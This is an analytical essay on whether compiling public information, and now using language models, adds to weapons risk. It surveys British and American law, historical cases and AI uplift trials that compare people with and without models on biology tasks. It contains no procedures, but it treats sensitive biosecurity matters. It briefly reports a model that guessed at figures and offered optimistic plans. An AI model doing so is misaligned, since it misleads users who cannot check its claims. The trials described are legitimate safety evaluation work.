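Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism", even without sharing it. A defendant who has a reasonable excuse is not guilty.

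The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained the offence in 2009 in two cases it decided together, *R v G* and *R v J*. G had collected material in prison and said he did it to "wind up" the officers. J had several thousand pages of documents and several hundred hours of recordings, according to 5KBW's *R v G; R v J [2009] UKHL 13*. Some of this material had an openly terrorist purpose. J said he had been researching military training because he might join the army in Gambia.

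The House of Lords held that a defendant's excuse for having the record must be objectively reasonable, and that G's was not, as Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J [2009] UKHL 13* reports. The Lords rejected the Court of Appeal's ruling a year earlier that any purpose unconnected with terrorism was a reasonable excuse, because a man with details of the Home Secretary's security system would then have a complete defense if he was only planning to steal her jewellery. The prosecution must prove that the defendant had the record, knew he had it and knew what kind of information it contained, and that the information was likely to give a terrorist practical help. It doesn't have to prove that he had a terrorist purpose.

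J pleaded guilty and complained to the European Court of Human Rights that nobody could know in advance what a jury would think reasonable. In *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the court declared his complaint inadmissible. The judges said that a new offence is always somewhat uncertain until courts have interpreted it, and they thought the House of Lords had made this one clear enough.

British judges have said little about material that is already public. In the Court of Appeal's *AY, R. v* (2010), the defendant's lawyer had apparently told the jury that the files were readily available on the internet. The judges did not rule on the point, and suggested that most of the lawyer's additional remarks were "advocate's colour". They said that information must be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". That test protects even a hard-to-find train timetable,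 which might help a terrorist but mostly helps passengers.

Later convictions confirm that publication is no defense in itself. Crimeline's *Bel [2021] EWCA Crim 1461* concerns a man who received two years in custody for possessing a well-known printed book. *Court of Appeal clarifies proper approach to applying the terrorism sentencing guidelines* (2025), from the London barristers' chambers 5SAH, describes a man convicted for possessing a handbook produced by the US Army. The jury acquitted him of two charges of disseminating terrorist publications. In *(Un)reasonable excuses* (2022), the legal scholar Kajsa Dinesson calls for reform of section 58, paying particular attention to how it treats autistic defendants.

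### What the courts might do with a biology guide

Suppose a retired microbiologist gathers published findings about a dangerous disease, removes those that later research contradicted, and arranges the rest in a clear guide. Every statement in the guide has a published source.

If she posts the guide on her website for anyone interested, American law almost certainly protects her. Under *Heine*, she would not break the espionage law even by mailing it to a foreign government. Section 842(p) does not apply either, unless she hopes that readers will use the guide for violence. The government's best chance would be Warren's reasoning, but that chance is poor. No American statute restricts all data about biological weapons the way the Atomic Energy Act restricts data about nuclear ones. Warren said the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute, but he was one trial judge,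 and no higher court reviewed the case. The government would also have to persuade another judge that the guide threatened direct and immediate harm, even though other people had already published everything in it.

If she instead emails the guide to a man who has told her that he is planning an attack, she may be committing a crime under section 842(p), even if he never acts. Prosecutors would have to show that the guide explains how to make or use a weapon, which a guide about symptoms and vaccines does not. They would not have to show that he learned anything new, so a page copied word for word from a textbook could be enough.

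If she keeps the guide on her laptop and shows nobody, she has broken none of the American laws. In Britain she could have committed an offence just by collecting the information, if it would be of practical use to a terrorist rather than of general use. A guide for doctors would probably count as being of general use. If it didn't, she would need a reasonable excuse, and research is a good one. In *AY* the judges gave the example of a student writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare, though they also thought that the more dangerous the information, the harder it is to excuse having it. Once she offers evidence of her excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent before the case can begin.

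A retired microbiologist would have little trouble explaining to a jury why she had compiled a guide from pages found with a search engine, but a self-taught young man who compiled the same guide might have a great deal, even if he did it out of curiosity and had no wish to hurt anyone.

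## Whether the effort of searching protects anything

In *Heine*, Learned Hand held that Congress had not meant to punish a man for sparing his readers the trouble of collecting public facts. The US Supreme Court gave that trouble legal weight in a 1989 privacy case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. It recognized practical obscurity, the protection that public records have because they are scattered and hard to find. The scattering of papers might also protect the public from a would-be attacker, but only if a long search would stop him.

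### One summary or many courthouses

A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania commission had described the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organized crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the men after they died but refused to release Charles Medico's. The requesters sued in 1979, according to the Reporters Committee's *Out of sight, out of bounds*, and the case reached the Supreme Court ten years later.

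The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. Most of those events are on public record somewhere, so the appeals court had considered Medico's privacy interest minimal at best. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between what someone might find through "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations" and a computerized summary held in one place. It also noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal history summaries, even though the separate events were public.

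The justices argued partly from cost. If the summaries were freely available, nobody would need the Freedom of Information Act to get them, and the government would not have paid to prepare and index them. This shows that searching costs something, but not that the cost would stop anybody. The requesters' behavior is more telling. They were professionals, and they spent ten years in court instead of touring the courthouses. (They also had a principle to defend, and an FBI summary would have carried more authority than a reporter's notes.)

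A rap sheet saves its reader the work of finding and combining records, but only some of the work of verifying them. The Court acknowledged that the sheets are sometimes wrong or incomplete, and sometimes include information about other people with similar names.

The Court mentioned prospective employers, landlords and lenders among the people who might want Medico's record. A landlord will not visit archives in several states to check on one tenant, so a long search deters him almost as well as a locked file would. Somebody who has decided to make a biological weapon has much more reason to persist. The ruling does not account for such differences between readers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) told agencies to ignore who was asking and why, because "disclosure to one is disclosure to all". Counterfactual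 availability, by contrast, has to be assessed for a particular person.

The Court also ruled on private citizens' rap sheets as a class rather than case by case. It could do this because it counted only one public benefit, learning what the government is up to, and thought the sheets revealed almost nothing about that. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but doubted the blanket rule. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress whose rap sheet showed a conviction for tax fraud five years earlier. A blanket rule for biology reviews would be even harder to defend.

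### Databases that answered in seconds

A few years before the ruling, American defense officials worried about the same change from scattered records to quick searches. In May 1986, the Washington Post article *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986) reported that the Pentagon wanted to limit foreigners' access to government and commercial databases. It said these databases, which covered biotechnology among other fields, could retrieve in seconds technical material that would otherwise take months of library research. A Soviet official had said openly at a conference in Rome that his country's researchers legally reached American databases through networks in Canada and Europe.

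Officials considered treating searches as exports and requiring foreigners to have a license, or planting software in the databases to detect suspicious combinations of search terms. Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, said he would favor a monitor on commercial news and research services if it could work without needless interference. A monitor would have added a risk of detection that a reader in a library doesn't face. But the companies promised their customers confidentiality, and the largest supplier mentioned in the story had 80,000 customers.

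President Reagan had already accepted the compilation argument in a 1984 directive, which warned that information "unclassified in isolation" can reveal secrets when combined. On October 29, 1986, his national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy under that directive. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986) defined sensitive information as anything whose disclosure, loss or misuse could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those interests included economic, agricultural and technological information, so the definition could cover almost anything an agency held.

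As written, the policy applied only to federal agencies and their contractors. But the public first heard of it on November 11, when Pentagon official Diane Fountaine told a convention of database companies that the only question was where the controls would go. The companies feared they would have to police their own customers. Another Pentagon official said the policy affected only the department's own systems, according to Physics Today's *Making waves*. The magazine later reported that the policy would have let defense officials review what went into Medline, the National Library of Medicine's medical research database.

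Howard Baker, the new White House chief of staff, revoked the policy on March 17, 1987. Scientific societies, librarians, civil liberties groups and database companies had all opposed it, but Baker's letter to Congress did not mention them. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) attributes the decision mainly to politics. Poindexter had lost his job over the secret arms sales to Iran, investigators had criticized the administration's obsession with secrecy, and Congress was preparing a bill to take control of unclassified computer systems away from the military. A version of that bill became law as the Computer Security Act of 1987, according to The Scientist's *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*.

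Some of the policy's opponents accepted that such information could be harmful. Free Government Information's *Hearing On Sensitive But Not Classified Information (1987)* recounts that librarians at a May 1987 hearing generally said the government should classify sensitive material so that they would not have to restrict it themselves. The scientists and officials who in 2005 recommended a firm line between classified and open research had a similar preference.

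Nobody in this dispute seems to have measured how much the databases helped an adversary. A 1984 Pentagon paper concluded that they saved Soviet military industries years of research and millions of rubles, but Physics Today remarked that the paper cited no evidence. The Soviet researchers' use of the databases shows that they valued finding information quickly, but not that they would otherwise have gone without it, since the Soviet state could pay people to spend months in libraries.

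### Whom a long search stops

The landlord and the Soviet researcher would give up at different points. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want a set of facts that takes 100 hours to assemble from public sources. Within a day, 990 would quit, and the other ten would keep going until they finished. If somebody then publishes a page that takes an hour to find and read, the number of people who get the facts rises from 10 to 1,000, while the ten determined people only save 99 hours each.

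Whether this matters depends on what the 990 could do with the facts. Suppose each of the ten has a one in 100 chance of using them to cause harm. Without the page, the expected number of harmful acts is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. If each of the 990 has a one in 100,000 chance, the page adds 990 × 0.00001, or about 0.01, which raises the total by about a tenth. If each has a one in 1,000 chance, the page adds 0.99, which makes the total nearly eleven times as high.

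Defenders of publication have good reason to prefer the lower figure. A person who won't read for 100 hours seems unlikely to finish a project that demands months of skilled and frustrating work. But someone who has read for a day without learning whether the goal is even possible may reasonably stop, and might have carried on if he had been given a clear page. A group can also divide the work, so that only one member needs the patience to search.

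Even the determined ten may be less dangerous if they have to search for longer, because during those 99 hours one of them may change his mind, quarrel with his friends or come to the attention of the police. Delay is more useful against someone in a passing rage than against a government.

### Three physicists and the open literature

The best-known test of what determined people can assemble from public sources is the Nth Country Experiment. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, ran it from May 1964 to April 1967 to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear bomb from unclassified information. The laboratory hired three men with recent doctorates, Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden, who had little or no background in nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

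They could use only open sources, but they worked inside the fence of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory and had security clearances, because the Atomic Energy Act would make their own ideas secret as soon as they had them. The laboratory kept them apart from its other staff to prevent even a hint as small as a raised eyebrow. They could communicate with the committee overseeing the experiment only in writing.

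The three achieved a workable design in about three years of part-time work, according to a State Department notice quoted by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. That is at most nine person-years, and probably much less. A government could easily spare that much labor, but it could take one person working alone in the evenings most of a career.

The result is strong evidence that trained people can find, select and combine scattered technical facts without inside help, but weaker evidence that they can verify their work. The physicists learned that their design would have worked because the experiment's organizers had access to the secret answer and could judge it. A real country would have had to build and test a bomb to find out. In *Weekly Document 8* (2012), on a blog about nuclear secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein stressed that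 designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material and building the device. His hunch was that the outcome would have been different with three more experienced physicists who knew some engineering and chemistry.

The Nth Country Experiment did the most to show that open sources were enough. Yet when the Energy Department partly declassified the experiment's summary report in 1995, it withheld much of it, including the bibliography of unclassified publications that the team had read, according to National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Since each publication was open, officials were presumably protecting the selection, as the Justice Department did with its Westlaw printouts.

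The laboratory did not run a second team that started with a good compilation, so no one knows how much of the three years one would have saved. It also did not test people without doctorates. The results may not apply well to biology either. Physicists can work out much of a design by calculating from well-established laws, whereas biologists often have to try a procedure to learn whether it works, and may not know why it failed. If a biological version of the experiment ended with a paper plan, there would be more doubt about whether the plan would work than there was about the nuclear design.

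### What al-Qaeda read

Al-Qaeda's biological program is a closer case, and its leaders were real adversaries. On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a fellow leader, Atif, about a book he had mostly read. He said that the group had noticed biological weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, reports that the two men started a program the next month, after studying Western biomedical books and other publications. Its budget was between $2,000 and $4,000.

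If al-Zawahiri was telling the truth, Western officials gave the group the idea, as in Bostrom's attention hazard, so the group's main obstacle had come before any of the four parts of search cost. Once the leaders were interested, they seem to have found scientific publications without much difficulty or expense.

Other evidence makes the memo less decisive. Harmouch (2026) describes al-Qaeda's pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a longstanding ambition. Years before the attacks of September 11, 2001, its leaders saw acquiring them as an obligation, and bin Laden called it a religious duty. Both accounts could be true, since the group could have wanted such weapons in general while Western warnings steered it toward biological ones. Al-Zawahiri may also have exaggerated, because he was recommending the subject to a colleague and the enemy's fear of these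 weapons was a good argument for acquiring them.

The attacks of 2001 revived a decades-old debate about how much published research helps the makers of biological weapons, as Petro observed in *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*. American forces later captured scientific literature that al-Qaeda had collected. In *Understanding Threats to Scientific Openness*, Petro and Relman (2003) treated such findings as evidence of how attackers might use open science, and called for scientists and security agencies to work more closely together.

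A captured collection shows that somebody found the papers and thought them worth keeping. Like the manuals police found in bomb makers' homes, it does not show that the owner chose well, could tell a sound result from a mistaken one, or could combine the findings. Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, but that doesn't prove that the difficulty of searching protected anyone, because a program can fail for many other reasons.

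The public evidence is also incomplete. An official American commission said in *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan*, a chapter of its report, that it had left out significant portions of its classified account because they could help al-Qaeda defeat American intelligence. Outsiders therefore have a few vivid documents from one group and cannot tell how typical they are.

### A survey of 629 public databases

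After September 11, federal agencies began removing maps and similar data from their websites for fear that terrorists would use them. Two agencies that produce maps then asked RAND, a research organization, whether the data posed a risk. RAND's team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and chose 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain information about critical places, according to *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004). It also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government.

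RAND's map specialists first marked every dataset that looked relevant. Specialists in how attackers choose and plan then rated each one for usefulness, and the team checked whether the same information was available elsewhere. The numbers fell at each stage:

| RAND's judgment | Datasets | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
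| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Critical to an attack | 0 | 0% |

Agencies had already withdrawn or locked the last four datasets. They had also withdrawn 35 others that RAND judged not useful, not hard to replace, or both.

People who knew maps very well flagged 493 datasets, but people who knew attacks considered only 36 useful. An unskilled attacker might make a similar mistake when selecting material and waste his time on what only looks important. Officials can make the same mistake, which may explain some of the 35 withdrawals.

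The drop from 36 to 4 is evidence about how hard the information is to find, and it favors the already-public defense. For most of the useful datasets, RAND found the same or similar information elsewhere, such as on company websites, in state records or on commercial maps. But RAND judged whether other sources existed and how easy they were to use, without watching anyone look for them. Its specialists had also spent several months searching, so what they considered readily available might not have been easy for an amateur to find.

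RAND thought attackers also had the advantage of flexibility. Someone who cannot learn enough about one target can pick another or settle for a cruder plan, so withholding a single item often protects little. General information about where places are was abundant, but detailed, current information about any one place was scarce. RAND therefore advised agencies to look hardest at the scarce kind and to weigh what the public would lose if they restricted it. According to RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), people use such information for disaster planning and to learn about environmental risks, among other things.

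Despite its size, the study provides limited evidence about the compilation argument, because it excluded sensitive information that could be created by joining data from different sources and rated the datasets one at a time. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker might gain more from several pieces together than from each alone. About 40% of the 70 datasets they ranked as having medium or low significance were tools that let users analyze or compare places, often by combining different kinds of data. They thought that people could reproduce most of these tools with simple analysis, but they did not test how many people would.

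Maps are also easier to verify than published laboratory results. Someone who doubts a map can often go and look at the place, but checking a laboratory result takes a laboratory or a trusted expert. Counting how many biology papers have close substitutes would therefore miss much of what a careful compiler adds. To measure that, researchers would have to give people a whole task and compare how far they got with and without help, as they have since done in trials of language models.

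## Whether language models add more than a web search

A language model can do much of a careful compiler's work in seconds, for anyone who asks. If it does that work well, finding scattered information takes almost no effort, and the scattering no longer protects anybody. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that a model, unlike a search engine, can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and raise points the user did not know to ask about. One of his examples was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose weapons program may have failed partly because its lead scientist misunderstood a basic fact. A textbook could have corrected him, but only if he had thought to check. Sandbrink left open whether the models of 2023 taught dangerous subjects better than a search engine.

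Anthropic has made a similar argument about more advanced models. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website can't help a reader who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A good enough model could guide people to reliable sources and answer their questions as they work.

An internet-only control group tests this claim directly. Researchers give two groups the same tasks and the same time. One group has the ordinary web, and the other has the web and a model. Since both can reach whatever is public, the difference between them estimates what the model adds:

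uplift = average score with the web and a model − average score with the web alone

Suppose 60% of people with a chatbot finish a task. If 55% of people with only the web also finish it, the chatbot has added five percentage points, and the already-public defense looks strong. If only 10% of them finish it, the chatbot has added 50 points. Without a web-only group, researchers would see the same 60% in both cases and couldn't distinguish between them.

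A trial's result applies only to the people, tasks and time limit it tested. Models might give a large advantage after one hour and none after 100, because people using only web search would have caught up by then.

### An hour at MIT and two larger trials

Early evidence came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic, then reported what they had learned. Soice, Rocha and colleagues, including Kevin Esvelt, described the exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). They concluded that chatbots would make dangerous biology accessible to people with little or no laboratory training.

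Critics objected that no group had worked without a chatbot, so nobody could say how far the same people would have got by searching the web for an hour. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it hard to say what the chatbots contributed. Soice and colleagues admitted that this was a classroom exercise and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

Their most relevant observation is that, in their judgment, the chatbots pointed beginners to the same publications an expert would choose. That would be a real help to someone who can't tell a good paper from a bad one. But they did not check whether the first page of search results would have done as well.

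In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial with the missing control group. RAND recruited 15 groups of three people, according to Walsh (2024), who criticized both trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Each group planned an imaginary biological attack, some with only the internet and others also with one of two language models. They had seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per person, and experts then scored how workable the plans were. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported no statistically significant difference between the plans made with and without a language model.

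LessWrong's *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks* gives the scores. On a nine-point scale, groups with the first model averaged 0.12 points higher than groups with the internet alone, and groups with the second averaged 0.56 points lower. The p-values were 0.87 and 0.25, so differences this large would often arise by chance even if the models had no effect.

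However, a result can fail to reach significance because the effect is small or because the trial is small. A rough calculation from those p-values, assuming normally distributed errors, gives a 95% interval of about −1.3 to +1.6 points for the first model and −1.5 to +0.4 for the second. So the first model might have raised scores by about a point and a half on a nine-point scale, or lowered them by more than a point. With so few groups, one unusually able member could also noticeably change an average.

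RAND's researchers suggested that planning a biological attack may be so hard that every group's plan was bound to be deficient. If so, a model could have improved the plans without making any of them workable. However, the trial's rules should have favored the models. No one was allowed to use printed books, and the models had probably learned from textbooks, so they may have provided some of what a library would. Even so, they did not measurably improve the plans.

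Mouton and colleagues also found that the models' troubling answers generally resembled information already on the internet. The scores are better evidence than this resemblance because they compare what people managed to do with the information.

OpenAI's trial was larger, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students who had studied some biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had a research version of GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, that refused less. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. The experts gained more, as the virologist Palacios would have expected, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

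Walsh thought both trials had too many limitations to settle anything and would be more useful for designing better ones. Companies were slow to run better trials. *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's safety ratings of AI companies, credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind. The index lists none for OpenAI, perhaps because it covered newer models than GPT-4. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources or a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. People with Claude did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

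### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates training data for models, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio worked with university researchers on a much more thorough comparison, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten of the novices, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the long coding tasks, each working either with models throughout or without them throughout.

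Participants had 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those in the internet-only condition could search freely but had to avoid the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. The others could use several of the best models of mid-2025 and compare the models' answers.

The main result was that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of being right that novices without them had (95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a smaller factor. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time after statistical adjustment, which makes their odds 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.6, or 13 percentage points. From the same 5% starting point, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies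 of about 12% and 27%.

This is a large improvement and clear evidence against the strongest version of the already-public defense, which holds that the same person would do about as well with a search engine. Even with models, though, the novices got more than four in five answers wrong. Many questions required picking every correct statement from a list, so one mistake made the whole answer wrong. On those questions, the wrong answers from people with models were also closer to correct than the wrong answers from people without them.

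The gains varied a good deal between tasks. These are average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Practical questions about human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| One of the coding tasks | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| The long virology task | 0.582 | 0.534 |

People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the long virology task, the difference was not statistically significant.

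Zhang and colleagues had scores from human experts for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the novices averaged 0.277 and the experts 0.222. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can do better on such questions than a specialist with neither, but it doesn't show that the novice has gained a specialist's expertise.

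Models working alone often did better still. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 and novices with models averaged 0.253, so the average novice would have nearly doubled his score by copying that model's answers. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, but about half were unsure what to make of different answers from different models, and someone who can't judge an answer may well reject a correct one. On a set of very hard questions from many fields, however, novices with models averaged 0.278 and the best model alone scored only 0.211, so going back and forth with a model can evidently help as well as hurt.

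The study has weaknesses that could exaggerate the gain. Participants inevitably knew which condition they were in, and people who know they lack the better tool may try less hard. Most of those doing the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. That gave them little reason to cheat, as the researchers point out, but also little reason to keep searching after an hour of failure, when a real attacker might persist.

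Everyone had to record a best guess every half hour, which gives some evidence about whether persistence helped. Scores in the internet-only condition barely changed over time, while scores with models improved on most sets. If the web had only been slower, the people using it would probably have caught up at least a little. They may have needed days rather than hours, or somebody to tell them what they were doing wrong.

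### Trained biologists with sixteen hours

The novices' results don't cover the people who seemed to gain most in OpenAI's trial. In 2026 Anthropic published a trial with biologists in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the general public. (A system card describes a new model and the tests its maker ran on it.) The participants had doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or defense. They had 16 hours to write a complete plan for difficult laboratory work that other scientists had already published.

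The trial therefore comes close to a pure test of the compilation argument. Participants could read the literature, and their task was to reconstruct a published method, so novelty can't explain the gap in scores. Twelve people with Mythos Preview scored about 0.64 on average, against about 0.37 for six people with only the internet. The control group's average is uncertain because the group was so small, but the difference was still statistically significant.

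The graders also counted critical failures, mistakes that would each ruin the procedure. There were 18 opportunities to make one. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best plan written with Mythos Preview contained two, and no participant produced a complete plan.

One can therefore report the uplift as a large gain of 0.27 points, or as no gain, because neither group produced a successful plan. The earlier formula for added risk uses the probability of harm, which is almost the same for a plan with four fatal mistakes as for one with ten if nobody corrects them. But the better plan might save months for a team with an expert who can find and fix the last few mistakes. Zero complete plans from 12 people is also weak evidence that such plans are impossible, since the 95% upper confidence bound on the true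 success rate is about 22%.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The median rating was 2, which meant specific help that saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4. Several experts independently found that the model helped most where they knew least, but one of them warned that people may simply miss mistakes outside their own field. That warning applies to most testimonials about chatbots, including those scientists have given to newspapers.

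Later models have done better on some exercises, but Anthropic has published less about how they compare with a web search. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that non-experts using the model did significantly better in chemistry than a group with only the internet. The most striking biology result came from a crop-protection exercise in which all six teams used the model. Three teams included plant disease specialists, and three had biologists from other areas. Two of the three teams without specialists beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

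If the graders were right, the model saved an enormous amount of time, but no team worked without it for comparison. In the exercise, where everyone had the model, specialist knowledge made less difference than one would expect. In a separate test, non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift in making harmful plans, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

In September 2026 Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better this time, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. They may have meant that they could not have done it in 16 hours, which would fit the earlier estimate of several weeks. Anthropic reported no internet-only group for this model, so although the card gives a good picture of what people can do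 with a newer model, it is hard to tell how much of that they owe to the model.

### What the gain consists of

In a trial, a higher score with a model is not enough to identify which part of the work the model did. It may have found sources faster, selected better ones, corrected the user's mistakes, connected facts that nobody had connected, or done work other than searching. The largest difference in Zhang and colleagues' study was on a coding task, where a model can write the program itself. Perfect summaries would not have written the program for the other group, so the 4.16 figure reflects more than the effort saved on searching.

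The long virology task is the best clue that finding and selecting sources matters. The researchers gave every participant the most important published paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. They suspect this was because participants now mainly had to read the literature rather than find it. If they are right, much of the gain on the other tasks came from finding the right sources.

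There are other explanations, however. The researchers gave the paper to the participants but not to the models, which had to find suitable literature themselves. Some models refused to help with parts of the task, and the instructions for human participants accidentally left out a section. The task also differed from the others in length and format. To isolate the effect of the paper, researchers would have to run the same task with and without it.

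Zhang and colleagues conclude from the study's written records that error correction may explain the improvement better than faster information gathering. They used a language model to classify the notes and answers that participants submitted. After adjustment, the correction of a major error was 37 percentage points more common when people had models, while independent research and explanation were not significantly more common. But the 95% interval for the 37-point difference runs from about 6 to 67 points, and only 12% of the participants with models called error detection the most useful kind of help. More of them named explaining concepts or finding information. Participants may have misjudged what helped them, and the model that classified their notes may also have made errors.

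These two clues are compatible. A person who starts from the wrong paper makes mistakes that careful reading won't fix, so a model that directs him to the right one both improves his selection and corrects an error. This does more than save time, because he might otherwise have kept using the wrong paper.

Models are least reliable at taking over verification. Even when novices with models said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 0.45, compared with about 0.35 for novices without models. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model offered optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at figures, then readily revised them if the user objected. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of its mistakes, but beginners often don't know which figures to question.

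There is little evidence that models make many new inferences like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. The experts who tested Mythos Preview praised how quickly it brought together literature from several fields, which they said could otherwise take weeks, but they were much less impressed by its originality. Testers of Mythos 5.1 said that it rarely produced novel ideas and kept returning to the same design. However, both groups were judging whole plans. A connection like Swanson's can be a single unremarkable sentence, and someone assessing a long document for boldness might not count it. AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures in the past few months, so a general inability to combine ideas seems unlikely to explain the lack of originality that testers reported. In biology, people may be unable to recognize a good new idea until somebody tests it.

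A better experiment would use more than two groups. Suppose, with invented scores, that people with only the web average 5%, people who also have an expert's reading list average 9%, people with a checked and ordered summary average 14%, and people with a model average 18%. The list would account for four points of the gain, checking and ordering for another five, and the remaining four would come from what only a responsive tool can do, such as answering follow-up questions. If the model group also averaged 14%, a good review article would be as helpful as a chatbot. Researchers could run this test on a harmless subject, so nobody would need to write a dangerous summary.

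Even a two-group comparison, with AI and without, is becoming hard to run. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run studies of this kind, including six studies in biology. The interviewees described models that changed during a trial, participants whose skill with AI varied, and AI features in so many everyday tools that a group without them is hard to arrange. Zhang and colleagues met the first problem when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, though few participants used it and it seems not to have affected the results. Web search without AI may soon exist only in experiments, which complicates the choice of baseline.

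All these tasks also took place on paper or on a screen. When the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial with novices in a laboratory, it found no significant gain in completing the trial's core tasks.

### What Anthropic saw on its own platform

Trials measure what people could do if researchers asked them to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described what some real users had done, including five cases of biological research that worried the company. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

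In one case, a researcher studying how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters had confined him to its weakest models. The company estimated that he got "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design", although study design is not usually considered clerical work. It thought he would have gained much more from a stronger model, which is plausible but still an estimate.

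In another case, a customer used a newer model, Claude Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan. A specialist could have written it without help, probably over days or weeks. The time saved is impressive, but a grant application is only a proposal, and Anthropic did not report whether the hypothesis was any good.

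The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the worrying cases, the help ranged from organizing documents to actually speeding up research. None of this evidence includes a control group. Some of the scientists went to considerable trouble to get the service, but, as with the Soviet users of American databases, their effort doesn't show what they would have missed without it.

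These scientists also differ from the people in most of the trials. Zhang and colleagues studied beginners who might never have found the right paper, while these users already had training, colleagues and in some cases laboratories. For them, finding published facts was probably the easiest part of the work. Anthropic also has reasons to estimate its own contribution as either low or high, because a low figure suggests that its safeguards work, while a high one suggests that its models are valuable and that rules for them are urgent.

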